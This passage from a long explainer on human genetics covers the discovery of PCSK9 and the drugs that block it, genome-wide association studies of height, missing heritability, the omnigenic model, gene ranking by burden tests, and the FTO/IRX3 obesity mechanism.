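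Cohen, Hobbs and colleagues tested that prediction in *Low LDL cholesterol in individuals of African descent* (2005). They sequenced the protein-coding part of *PCSK9* in 128 people with low LDL, half of them African American. The 128 came from the 3,553 participants in the Dallas Heart Study, according to the commentary *Cholesterol, racial variation and targeted medicines*. The team found two mutations that cut the protein short. About 2% of African Americans carried one or the other, compared with fewer than 0.1% of European Americans, and carriers had 40% less LDL cholesterol. Levels of other blood fats were similar in carriers and non-carriers, according to BioSpace's *Mutation Tied To Low LDL-C Common In African Americans*, and the mutations were about as common in a separate sample of 850 African Americans from Illinois.

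Choosing people with very low LDL made the mutations much easier to find. Suppose that 2% of a population are carriers, and that their LDL is on average 1.25 standard deviations below everyone else's, roughly a 40% reduction. About a third of the carriers would then be in the lowest 5% of the population by LDL, and they would make up 13% of that group. A researcher who sequenced 64 people from the group would expect to find about eight carriers, compared with one or two among 64 people chosen at random. But the method depends on a large effect. If the mutation lowered LDL by only 0.05 standard deviations, carriers would make up about 2.2% of the lowest group, barely more than their 2% share of the population.

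In 2006 Cohen and colleagues examined whether carriers also had less heart disease, using data from a study that had followed middle-aged Americans for 15 years. *Common Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Clinical Cardiology and Dietary Intervention* reports that Black participants with one of the two mutations had 88% less coronary disease than those without. White participants more often carried R46L, a milder variant that changes one amino acid in the protein, and those who did had 47% less coronary disease.

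The first figure was very uncertain because there were fewer than 90 Black carriers. *PCSK9 Loss-of-Function Variants* (Kent, Rosenson and colleagues, 2017) pooled nine studies, including the 2006 study, and found less protection. In the table, the 2006 ratios are hazard ratios, which compare rates over time, and the 2017 ratios are odds ratios.

| Analysis | Participants | Carriers | LDL cholesterol in carriers | Coronary disease, ratio (95% interval) |
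|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Black participants | 3,363 | 2.6% | 28% lower | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.81) |
| 2006, white participants | 9,524 | 3.2% | 15% lower | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.79) |
| 2017, African American participants | 17,459 | 2.3% | 35 mg/dL lower | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.92) |
| 2017, white participants | 31,306 | 3.1% | 13 mg/dL lower | 0.82 (0.63 to 1.06) |

Some of the drop is expected from the winner's curse, which also affects small studies of real effects. Kent and colleagues offer other reasons. They excluded people who already had heart disease, and they started counting after 1995, when more high-risk people were taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Their result for white participants is compatible with no protection, although an earlier analysis of 55,359 people had found an odds ratio of 0.72 for the same variant. In both analyses in the table, the group with the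 larger reduction in LDL also had the larger reduction in disease.

Sequencing many more people has since supported the finding for the stronger mutations. *Association of rare protein truncating DNA variants in APOB or PCSK9* covers 209,537 people, of whom 0.4% had a mutation that cut one of those two proteins short. People with these mutations had about half the risk of coronary disease that other people had, both in the American studies and in the UK Biobank.

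### From the gene to drugs

People born with a disabled copy of *PCSK9* have low LDL all their lives. Their good health did not prove that a patient could get the same benefit by starting a drug at 60. Drug companies developed antibodies that bind PCSK9 in the blood and keep it away from the LDL receptor. American and European regulators approved the first two, evolocumab and alirocumab, in 2015, when the main evidence for them was that they lowered LDL.

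In FOURIER, a randomised trial in patients who already had diseased arteries and were taking statins, the antibody evolocumab reduced major cardiovascular events by 15%. Another antibody, alirocumab, achieved the same reduction in the randomised trial ODYSSEY OUTCOMES. These reductions are smaller than the difference between carriers and non-carriers, even though the antibodies lower LDL by more than the mutations do. One likely reason is that the trials lasted only a few years, while the carriers had had lower LDL since birth. The genetic studies correctly indicated that blocking PCSK9 would help, but they did not show how much a few years of treatment would achieve.

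A later trial, VESALIUS-CV, tested evolocumab in 12,257 people at high risk who had never had a heart attack or stroke. The drug reduced first strokes by 24% (Steinzor, 2026, *Evolocumab Cuts First-Stroke Risk, Shows MACE Benefit Up to 8 Years*). Its manufacturer, Amgen, announced that the risk of death fell by 20% (Hodson, 2026, *Study: Evolocumab Reduces Risk for Patients at High Risk*). Kent and colleagues had found no association between *PCSK9* variants and stroke, but their data included only 71 strokes among carriers, too few to rule out a 24% reduction.

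Companies have also found other ways to block PCSK9. Inclisiran, injected twice a year, stops liver cells from making the protein. In November 2026 its manufacturer, Novartis, announced that the drug had significantly reduced cardiovascular events in a trial with more than 16,000 patients. The company will not publish the size of the effect until 2027, according to Steinzor (2026), in *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial*. Enlicitide, the first pill that blocks PCSK9, received US approval in July 2026. It lowered LDL by 55.8% compared with placebo, according to Steinzor (2026), in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*. Regulators have not yet approved it for preventing heart attacks, because no trial has shown that it does, according to HCPLive's *PCSK9 Inhibitors* (2026).

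Regulators have good reason to ask for that evidence. The drug pelacarsen greatly lowers lipoprotein(a), a different cholesterol-carrying particle, but it failed to prevent heart attacks in a large trial (Vohnoutka, 2026, *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks*).

### Why the search succeeded

Depression researchers had picked the serotonin transporter gene because of a theory about the illness. The search that led to *PCSK9* began with linkage in families, which narrowed it to 41 genes before anyone had to guess how the right one worked. If the linkage was real and the gene was in the region, even a gene picked from it at random had a 1 in 41 chance of being the right one. Under the formula from the previous section, with 80% power and a 5% threshold, a significant result would raise that chance to about 29%, compared with 0.1% in the illustration for depression.

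That is still not enough to rely on, but the researchers could also test the protein's effects in animals, and the experiments agreed with the human evidence. Mice with extra PCSK9 lost LDL receptors, and in 2005 researchers showed that mice without the gene had more receptors and less cholesterol. The human mutations fitted this pattern, since overactive PCSK9 raised LDL and disabled PCSK9 lowered it. In the depression research, by contrast, an association in either direction would have fitted the theory.

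The search could succeed without the biological theory being right in every detail. PCSK9 belongs to a family of enzymes that cut other proteins, and Seidah writes that his laboratory found it hard to accept that this one cuts only itself. One clue was that people with a single disabled copy of the gene had much lower LDL. Losing half of an enzyme often makes little difference, because the remaining half can carry out most of the reactions, but halving the amount of a protein that acts by binding to receptors reduces the number of receptors it can remove.

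The short path from PCSK9 to LDL levels also helped the search. The gene controls the number of receptors that remove LDL, and a blood test measures LDL directly. Any path from a serotonin gene to a diagnosis of depression is much longer, and many other influences act along the way.

The size of the effect mattered at least as much. If 2% of people carry a mutation that lowers LDL by 1.25 standard deviations, as assumed above, a study of about 260 people would have 80% power at the 5% threshold. A study of about 1,300 would have the same power at the much stricter genome-wide threshold. For the strongest depression variant known before 2019, reaching that power would take about 34,100 people even at the 5% threshold.

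Few genes are as favourable for a targeted search as *PCSK9*. *Association of low frequency and rare coding sequence variants* examined whether the gene was "a paradigm or an isolated exception". The study tested more than 200,000 uncommon variants in 56,538 people and found no new genes for LDL cholesterol. Four variants had large effects on other blood fats, but none was associated with coronary disease.

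Two of the best-known successes of candidate-gene research also involved large effects. The first was in Alzheimer's disease. Family studies had linked the disease to part of chromosome 19, and laboratory work had shown that the protein made by a gene there, *APOE*, binds to the material that forms plaques in patients' brains. In 1993 Corder and colleagues found, in 42 families, that the risk of the disease rose from 20% in people with no copies of one form of *APOE* to about 90% in those with two. The second involved the HLA region, a group of genes that help immune cells recognise infections. Experiments on mice had shown that the equivalent region affected immune responses. In 1973 Brewerton and colleagues found one HLA variant in 72 of 75 patients with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and in only 3 of 75 controls. Researchers later found other large HLA effects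 in autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes. Researchers still disagree about how the *APOE* and spondylitis variants cause disease, so finding them did not require knowing the mechanism. As with *PCSK9*, though, researchers had evidence from families or experiments that pointed to the right part of the genome, and the effects were large enough to show up in small samples.

The success of targeted searches in genetics has therefore depended on how good the reason was for choosing a gene and how large the gene's effect was. Schizophrenia researchers, for example, had a good reason to test *DRD2*, but its effect was too small for their studies to detect.

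## Height and the whole-genome scan

A GWAS can detect effects as small as that of *DRD2* if enough people take part, and geneticists have taken the method furthest with height. Family studies suggest that height is about 80% heritable. Because it is easy to measure, researchers could combine data from millions of people. They have now found more than 12,000 reliable associations, which cover nearly all the regions of the genome where common variants affect height in people of European ancestry.

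### How a scan works

A GWAS starts with a genotyping array, a chip covered in short pieces of DNA that each bind to one form of a known variant. A machine detects which pieces have bound DNA from a person's blood or saliva, and so records whether they have zero, one or two copies of each form. The UK Biobank's arrays measured up to 825,927 variants, according to *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders*.

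Many more variants exist, but a subset can stand for the rest because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it with $r^2$, the squared correlation between the number of copies people have of each variant. If a measured variant has an $r^2$ of 0.8 with an unmeasured one that affects height, it carries 80% of the signal, so a study needs 1.25 times as many people to detect the effect as it would if it measured the height variant directly.

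Researchers can also infer variants they did not measure, as Border and colleagues did for 5-HTTLPR. This step, called imputation, relies on a reference set of sequenced genomes. It expanded the UK Biobank data to about 93 million variants. Because a scan relies on correlation, it usually identifies only a region, and researchers need other methods to find the responsible variant and gene.

The next step is to fit one regression for each variant:

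$$y_i = a + b\,g_i + c_1 k_{i1} + c_2 k_{i2} + \dots + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the height of person $i$, $g_i$ is the number of copies of the variant they carry (0, 1 or 2), the $k$ terms are adjustments such as age and sex, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects their height. Researchers want to estimate $b$, the average difference in height for each extra copy. For a disease, researchers use a version of the equation that gives an odds ratio.

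Dividing the estimate of $b$ by its standard error gives a test statistic, $z$. If $p$ is the variant's frequency, $n$ is the number of people and $b$ is in standard deviations of height, then on average:

$$z^2 \approx 1 + n \times 2p(1-p)\,b^2$$

The quantity $2p(1-p)\,b^2$ is the share of variation in height that the variant explains. Detecting a variant that explains a tenth as much equally reliably therefore requires ten times as many people. A common variant is also easier to detect than a rare one with the same effect.

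### Adjusting for ancestry

False associations caused by differences in ancestry can be much larger than the real effects of most variants. Suppose that half of a sample comes from a population with an average height of 178 cm and half from one with an average of 174 cm. A variant with no effect on height has a frequency of 60% in the taller population and 40% in the shorter one. A regression on the whole sample would estimate that each copy of the variant adds about 8 mm of height. Recruiting more people would only make this false result more statistically significant.

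To prevent this, researchers compute principal components, the axes along which the genotypes in their sample vary most. These axes tend to follow ancestry; one might run from northern to southern Europe. Researchers add each person's position on the first 10 or 20 axes to the regression, which then in effect compares people of similar ancestry.

The adjustment works better for some traits than for others. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in 34 traits comes from differences in DNA. For years of education and scores on a reasoning test, the initial estimates were between 48% and 61%, according to *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal. The estimates fell to 40–43% when the team adjusted for principal components,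 and to 32–34% when they also adjusted in detail for where in Britain people were born. Nobody knows whether the two adjustments together were too little or too much. The same adjustments barely changed the estimate for height.

Comparing siblings is a stricter check because full siblings have the same ancestry, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a variant each child inherits. If the height variants merely reflected ancestry, they would not predict which sibling is taller. In the largest height study, described below, they explained about 33% of the variation in height between siblings.

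### The threshold

The usual GWAS threshold, 5 in 100 million, allows for a million tests at the 5% level. Researchers may test many more variants than that, but because neighbouring variants are correlated, testing all the common ones in a European population amounts to roughly a million independent tests. If none of the million had any effect, the probability of even one false positive would be:

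$$1 - (1 - 0.00000005)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.049$$

The threshold depends on the number of tests. Wainschtein and colleagues used one ten times stricter because they had sequenced whole genomes, which adds millions of rare variants to test. A scan that tests each of 18,524 genes once can use a looser threshold, about 2.7 in a million.

The formula used above for candidate genes shows how much a strict threshold helps. With the same prior of 1 in 1,000, but with 80% power and the genome-wide threshold, the probability that a significant result is true is:

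$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.00000005} \approx 0.99994$$

That is above 99.9%, compared with about 0.1% in the illustration for a small candidate-gene study. Most of the improvement comes from the threshold. Even with 1% power, the probability would be 99.5%. With 80% power and a prior of 1 in a million, it would be 94%. An underpowered GWAS therefore misses most real effects, but the few it reports are usually real.

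The genome-wide threshold requires a moderate increase in sample size. As in the *PCSK9* example, a study needs about five times as many people to keep 80% power, but each test is a million times less likely to produce a false positive.

The formula accounts only for chance, not for errors from ancestry or faulty genotyping, so researchers also try to replicate their results in people who were not in the original study. They need to test only the variants that passed, so a threshold of 0.001 is strict enough for 50 variants. The new sample also gives estimates of the effects without the winner's curse, because researchers did not use its data to select the variants. Replication is less useful against ancestry errors if both samples contain the same mixture of populations.

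### From 54 regions to 12,111 variants

The first three genome-wide studies of height, published in 2008, had more than 50,000 participants in total and found 54 associated regions, or loci. Pośpiech, Teisseyre and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* that researchers had not previously linked most of these regions to height, and that known biology gave no reason to choose many of them as candidates. Together the 54 regions explained only about 5% of the variation in height. In 2010 a study of more than 180,000 genomes raised the number of regions to 180.

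The largest study so far is *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022). It combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of them of European ancestry, and tested about 1.4 million variants. About 18% passed the threshold, mostly because they were correlated with a neighbour that did. The team then fitted nearby variants together and kept the 12,111 that still contributed independently.

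To see how the results depended on sample size, they also analysed earlier studies and parts of their own data with the same method. The counts in the table therefore differ from those in the original publications.

| Data | People | Variants found | Share of the genome within 35,000 letters of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 study | 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 2014 study | 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 2018 study | 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
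| 2022, European ancestry, without 23andMe customers | 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2022, European ancestry, 23andMe customers only | 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 2022, all European ancestry | 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 2022, all ancestries | 5,314,291 | 12,111 | about 21% |

The variants have tiny effects. In people of European ancestry, the 12,111 variants together explain about 40% of the variation in height, or 0.0033% each on average. A variant that explains this average share and has a frequency of 30% changes height by about 0.009 standard deviations per copy. The standard deviation of height among adults of the same sex is about 7 cm, so each copy adds or subtracts roughly 0.6 mm.

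The effects were so small that the team could not replicate most of the variants individually. In their second sample, 49,160 people from the Estonian Biobank, an average variant had only about a 25% chance of reaching even the 5% significance threshold. So they compared the estimates as a set. The effects in the two samples had a correlation of 0.93, and more than 75% of the variants with a frequency above 1% had effects in the same direction in both, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence for the list as a whole but weaker evidence for any particular variant.

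The list also identifies the regions that account for nearly all of the variation in height due to common variants. The 12,111 variants fall into 7,209 segments of DNA, which cover about 21% of the genome. Yengo and colleagues estimated that common variants inside these segments account for essentially all of that variation in people of European ancestry and more than 90% of it in the other groups. When the team drew segments around randomly chosen variants with similar properties, those segments accounted for only 27%, about what one would expect from the number of variants they contained.

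The 12,111 variants predict height much less well outside the European-ancestry group. They explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, about 11% among people of mainly African ancestry, and at most about 20% in the South Asian, East Asian and Hispanic groups. The variants' estimated effects correlate at between 0.64 and 0.99 across groups, which suggests that the biology is fairly similar. The main problem is that many of the variants are only correlated with neighbouring variants that affect height. These correlations differ between populations, so a variant that is a good stand-in among Europeans may be a poor one among Africans. Differences in these correlations and in how common the variants are could together explain up to 84% of the loss of accuracy between the European and African groups.

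Even for Europeans, the average height of a person's parents predicts the person's height about as well as the best genetic score does. Each explains about 44% of the variation, and together they explain about 55%, because the score can also predict differences between siblings, which the parents' average cannot.

Where several height variants lay close together, the region was 2.5 times as likely as expected to contain a gene already known to cause a disorder of skeletal growth. The densest cluster, with 25 variants, was near *ACAN*, a gene that can cause short stature when mutated. About 250,000 people were enough to identify the broad biological processes involved, and the same groups of related genes stood out at every sample size. Larger samples mainly helped to locate more variants and improve predictions.

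Some traits have a much simpler genetic basis. Common variants influence red hair mostly through one gene, *MC1R*, and a single variant near *OCA2* largely determines whether eyes are blue or brown. Pośpiech and colleagues describe how researchers found both genes before genome-wide scans existed and how the scans then confirmed them. For common diseases, the effects are usually small. By April 2018, geneticists had catalogued almost 5,000 common-variant associations with odds ratios below 1.5 and only 111 with odds ratios above 3 (NHGRI, 2019).

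Yengo and colleagues estimated that reaching a similar level of completeness would take very roughly 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index. In earlier forecasts of this kind for height, 6,000 to 7,000 variants were expected to account for over 90% of the effect of common variants, but it took about 10,000 to account for 80–90%.

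### The missing heritability

Family studies implied that genetic differences accounted for about 80% of the variation in height, but the variants geneticists had found by 2008 explained only about 5%. Other traits had similar gaps, and the problem became known as missing heritability. Geneticists proposed three main explanations. There might be very many common variants with effects too small to detect, there might be rare variants that the arrays did not measure, or the family studies might have overestimated heritability, for instance because relatives share environments as well as genes.

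In 2010 Yang and colleagues tested the idea of many small effects without having to identify any of the variants. They looked at whether people who were not related, but whose DNA happened to be slightly more similar than average, were also more similar in height. For two people $j$ and $k$, the model is:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = A_{jk}\,\sigma_g^2, \qquad h^2_{SNP} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

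Here $A_{jk}$ measures how similar the two people are across the measured variants, $\sigma_g^2$ is the variation in height that those variants account for, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the rest. The differences in $A_{jk}$ between pairs are very small, but 4,000 people make about 8 million pairs. Common variants accounted for about 45% of the variation in height, so most of this heritability was not missing. As the geneticist Peter Visscher argued in the NHGRI summary, the individual effects were too small to pass a strict threshold. Yengo and colleagues later confirmed this by finding the variants or their close neighbours.

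That still left a gap between 45% and 80%. To look for the rest, Wainschtein and colleagues applied the same general approach to about 40 million variants in the complete genome sequences of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, including variants carried on as few as 1 in 10,000 copies of the genome. They then compared the results with estimates based on how closely relatives in the same database resembled one another.

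On average across 34 traits, the sequenced variants accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of this, and variants with a frequency below 1% contributed 20. The two estimates did not differ significantly for 15 traits. The heritability estimates for height still differed, at 71% from the sequences and 88% from relatives. For telomere length, the length of the protective ends of chromosomes, they were 13% and 38%.

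A later analysis of many of the same genomes, *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, put the figure for height at 74%, about a ninth of which came from variants with a frequency below 1%. Essentially all of that ninth came from DNA close to common variants already on the list, so the rare variants provided more evidence for known regions than for new ones.

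Wainschtein and colleagues suggest that what is still missing could lie in even rarer variants, in large rearrangements of DNA that standard sequencing detects poorly, or in the 8% of the genome absent from the reference sequence they used. The estimates from relatives could also be too high, because the effects of genes may depend on one another or on the environment.

Astral Codex Ten, in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, notes that people on both sides regard the study as decisive but disagree about what it decided. The answer depends largely on which estimates the results are compared with. The 88% figure is relative to estimates from all kinds of relatives in the UK Biobank, which are lower than typical estimates from twins. The Infinitesimal compares the new results with twin studies instead. It points out that whole-genome sequencing,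 sibling comparisons, and a method that controls for the parents' DNA all give an average heritability of about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%. It concludes that twin studies give roughly double the true figure.

The argument is strong for averages, because the three methods have different weaknesses and the studies used different groups of people. It is weaker for any single trait, because the three studies mostly looked at different traits and the twin estimates came from other publications. For height, sequencing already gives an estimate above 70%, not far below the usual twin estimate of 80%. For body-mass index, sibling comparisons give 39–55% and sequencing gives about 34%, which might mean that interactions between genes, or between genes and environments, play a real part. For education and intelligence, the two sides still disagree about how much of the gap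 comes from the environment.

### Does every gene matter?

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) observed in *An expanded view of complex traits* that the variants associated with a disease are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the disease, rather than concentrated in the biological pathways that seem to drive it. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants have some effect on height, according to Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*. In schizophrenia, rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease, many of the associated regions contained genes that nearly every cell uses for basic maintenance.

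Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which a few **core genes** affect the trait directly. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are **peripheral genes**, which affect the trait only by changing how active the core genes are. Because the genes in a cell regulate one another through a dense network, a change to almost any of them has some small effect on the core genes.

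Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned this into a mathematical model. It treats the expected value of the trait as a weighted sum over the $M$ core genes:

$$E[Y] = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is how active core gene $j$ is in a person, $\bar{x}_j$ is its average activity, and $\gamma_j$ is its effect on the trait. If a variant near a peripheral gene changes the activity of each core gene $j$ by $\beta_j$, the variant's total effect on the trait is the sum of $\gamma_j \beta_j$ over all the core genes. Each such effect is weak, but there are far more peripheral genes than core ones. Suppose 20 variants near core genes each explain 0.5% of the variation in a disease, and 5,000 variants near peripheral genes each explain 0.01%. The core variants then account for 10% of the variation and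 the peripheral ones for 50%.

If the model is right, a GWAS with enough participants will mostly identify genes that reveal little about how the disease works. The geneticist David Goldstein told Quanta Magazine that this matters a great deal for interpreting such studies, because researchers had tended to treat even weakly associated regions as leads for new treatments.

A simpler explanation for why diseases involve so many genes is that each disease involves many processes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, each of which has its own genetics. But *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* argues that this explanation is incomplete, because even the level of a single substance in the blood, such as urate, can depend on a very large number of variants.

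Naomi Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that nobody had shown that core genes exist for most diseases. They accepted that a few conditions have them. A defect in one gene causes Huntington's disease, for example, and variants elsewhere in the genome influence when the symptoms start and how severe they become. But most common diseases might result from many small disturbances across the genome, combined with the environment, without acting through a small set of core genes. Wray and colleagues argued that researchers should use the data on each disease to determine whether it has core genes, rather than assume that it does. Boyle and colleagues had acknowledged that some diseases might not have core genes.

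Other critics thought the omnigenic model added little. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher had already shown how a trait could depend on an unlimited number of genes with infinitely small effects, and *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* describes the omnigenic model as one version of the ordinary polygenic model. The newer model adds a claim about mechanism, that the small effects converge on a few core genes. Researchers can test that claim if they can identify the core genes independently, but the model explains nothing if they label genes "core" only after seeing which ones have large effects.

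The height data have since narrowed the dispute a little. Boyle and colleagues (2017), replying to commentators in *Omnigenic Model*, wrote that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain variants that measurably affect height. Yengo and colleagues found that segments covering about a fifth of the genome account for nearly all the effect of common variants. This makes it less likely that every part of the genome matters, although some of the earlier, wider signal may have come from variants that were only correlated with the important ones. Still, if genes were evenly spread, a fifth of the genome would contain about 4,000 of them, which is too many to study individually, whether or not a few are core genes.

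Pritchard heard that reviewers had cited the model when rejecting proposals for new genome-wide studies. He told Quanta Magazine that this was a misreading, since the model explained why such studies are hard but did not imply that researchers should stop doing them.

### Which genes matter most?

A researcher faced with thousands of associations might start with the most significant ones. In *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) examined what a ranking by significance measures. They compared two kinds of open-ended search, the standard GWAS and the **burden test**, on 209 traits in the UK Biobank. The burden test groups together everyone who carries a rare variant that disables a given gene, and tests whether these carriers differ from other people. It makes one test per gene and shows directly which gene is involved.

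The two methods often identified different genes. For each trait, the team took the significant genes from the burden test and the same number of genes from the top regions of the GWAS. Only 480 of the 1,852 burden genes (26%) were in a top GWAS region. The overlap was this low even though the team favoured agreement by assuming that any significant burden gene in a GWAS region was the right gene for that region.

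The gene *NPR2*, which can cause short stature when mutated, ranked second in the burden test for height, but its region ranked only 243rd in the GWAS. The region around *HHIP*, a gene involved in bone formation, ranked third in the GWAS with a p-value of about $10^{-185}$, but no gene in that region had a noticeable signal in the burden test. Both genes have a plausible role in growth, so it would be wrong to dismiss either result as a false positive.

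To explain the difference, Spence and colleagues distinguish a gene's importance from its specificity. **Importance** is the square of the effect that disabling the gene has on the trait, written $\gamma_1^2$. **Specificity** is that importance divided by the gene's total importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction:

$$\Psi = \frac{\gamma_1^2}{\sum_t \gamma_t^2}$$

Suppose that disabling gene A changes height by 1 unit and does nothing else, while disabling gene B changes height and nine other traits by 2 units each. Measured by squared effect, gene B is four times as important for height, but its specificity is 4/40, or 0.1, compared with 1 for gene A.

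The burden test favours gene A because of natural selection. The strength of its signal depends on the gene's importance and on the frequency $p$ of disabling variants:

$$z^2 \propto \gamma_1^2\,p(1-p)$$

If disabling a gene does a lot of damage, people with such variants have fewer children and the variants stay rare. In the team's model, $p(1-p)$ is proportional to $\mu L / s$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate, $L$ is the number of places where a mutation would disable the gene, and $s$ is the strength of selection. Selection in turn depends on the gene's effects on all traits, so $s$ is roughly $\sum_t \gamma_t^2$. Substituting these into the expression gives:

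$$z^2 \propto \mu L \times \frac{\gamma_1^2}{\sum_t \gamma_t^2} = \mu L\,\Psi$$

Importance now counts only as part of specificity. The gene's length also counts, even though it has nothing to do with height, because a longer gene has more places where a disabling mutation can occur.

A GWAS also favours specificity, but in variants rather than genes. Many variants lie outside genes and change a gene's activity in only one tissue or at one stage of development. Such a variant could affect height alone even if the gene has many functions and is nearly essential for survival. This would explain how a region can have a very strong signal in a GWAS and none in a burden test. Chance also affects the strength of a signal, because a variant's frequency drifts randomly over generations. A variant with a frequency of 50% produces a signal about five times as strong as one with the same effect and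 a frequency of 5%, by the formula for $z^2$ given earlier.

Part of this argument rests on theory, because nobody can measure a gene's effects on every trait that matters for survival. As a substitute for specificity, Spence and colleagues measured how concentrated a gene's activity is in the tissue most relevant to a trait. Across nine traits, genes with more concentrated activity had stronger signals in the burden test, as the model predicts. The effect of gene length is easier to check. Longer genes had effects that were easier to detect but not noticeably larger.

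Ranking genes by estimated effect instead of significance does not solve the problem, because the estimates are least precise for the genes under the strongest selection. In an earlier version of the paper, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2024) reported that 4 of the 10 genes with the largest estimated effects on height might have no effect. A better method is to add up the GWAS signals from all the variants that act on a gene. If a gene is important, even variants that change its activity slightly will affect the trait, so more variants will add to the total. The team used the strength of selection on a gene as a proxy for its importance, and found that this total tracked it more closely than the burden test did.

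The best way to rank genes also depends on what the ranking is for. A drug that targets a highly specific gene may have fewer side effects, which might be why evidence from burden tests predicts success in drug trials better than evidence from GWAS. But if a drug could be confined to the right tissue, targeting the gene with the largest effect might do more good, even if that gene has many other functions.

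## From an associated region to a mechanism

A GWAS hit identifies a region of the genome associated with a trait. To explain the association, researchers have to find out which variant in the region has the effect, which gene it acts on and in which kind of cell, and how the change in that gene affects the body.

Each of these steps is difficult. Because neighbouring variants are correlated, dozens of them can have nearly identical statistics. *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues, 2015) reports that 93% of top hits lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Such variants probably act through **enhancers**, stretches of DNA that control how actively a cell uses a gene. Because DNA folds, an enhancer can touch and control a gene more than a million letters away without affecting nearer ones. Although nearly all of a person's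 cells contain the same DNA, different kinds of cell use different enhancers, sometimes only for a few days of development.

### The obesity region in FTO

In 2007, genome-wide studies found a strong association between obesity and a group of variants inside one gene, *FTO*, whose name now stands for "fat mass and obesity associated". People with two copies of the risk form weighed about 3 kg more than people with none, according to *RNAs and RNA-Binding Proteins in Immuno-Metabolic Homeostasis and Diseases*.

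*Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* explains that *FTO* was the main candidate because of its position and experiments on mice. Fasting reduced the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, and altering its activity there changed how much the mice ate (*FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression and BMI*). Mice with less *Fto* activity had less fat, and those with more *Fto* activity became obese.

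These experiments showed that *FTO* affects body weight, but they did not show that the human variants change how the gene works. None of the variants alters the FTO protein, and researchers could not connect them to the gene's activity. The mouse results also did not single out *FTO*, because most nearby genes have some link to body weight, according to *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues, 2021). A plausible biological story was therefore too easy to find, as it was for the schizophrenia candidates.

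In 2014 researchers reported which genes the region physically touches. They used a method that fixes folded DNA in place and identifies which stretches lie side by side. In humans, mice and zebrafish, the obesity region touched the start of both *FTO* and *IRX3*, a gene far outside the region. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of *IRX3* but not *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25 to 30% less than normal mice, and blocking the gene in the hypothalamus alone had similar effects.

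Claussnitzer and colleagues went through the steps from region to mechanism in 2015, mostly using human fat cells. To find the relevant cell type, they compared maps of active regulatory DNA in 127 cell types. In fat-cell precursors, the region contained an unusually long enhancer of 12,800 letters. They attached pieces of the region to a gene that makes cells glow, so that brightness indicated the enhancer's activity. The risk version was 2.4 times as active as the other.

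To find the gene, they used a map of DNA folding to narrow the possibilities to eight genes. They measured their activity in fat-cell precursors from 20 people with two copies of the risk form and 18 with none. Only *IRX3* and its neighbour *IRX5* differed between the groups. The difference did not appear in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a small minority of the cells.

The region contains 89 common variants that Europeans usually inherit together. To choose among them, the team compared regulatory DNA across species and looked for a variant that disrupted a pattern preserved by evolution. The best match was rs1421085, where a T changes to a C. The protein ARID5B binds to the T version and represses the enhancer. It does not bind to the C version, so *IRX3* and *IRX5* become about twice as active early in the fat cell's development.

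The precursors can develop into white fat cells, which store energy, or beige ones, which burn it as heat. Cells from people with the risk form produced about a fifth as much heat as cells from people without it. When the team reduced the activity of *IRX3* or *IRX5* in the risk cells, heat production rose sevenfold.

The strongest evidence came from editing the single letter. Changing the C to a T in cells from a patient with the risk form lowered the activity of both genes and raised heat production sevenfold. Changing the T to a C in cells from someone without the risk form doubled the activity of both genes, and changing it back reversed the effect. The edits altered only this variant, which an association study could hardly have separated from the nearby variants correlated with it.

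### What remains disputed

The editing experiment shows that one letter can control *IRX3* and *IRX5* in fat-cell precursors, but not that this is the main reason carriers weigh more. Claussnitzer and colleagues thought the variant worked through fat tissue and not the brain, but people with the risk form also tend to differ in what and how much they eat. Sobreira and colleagues, including Claussnitzer, found in data from 118,950 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe that variants in the *FTO* region had the second strongest association in the genome with preferring sweet food to salty food. Mice without *Irx3* were also less keen on sugar than normal mice.

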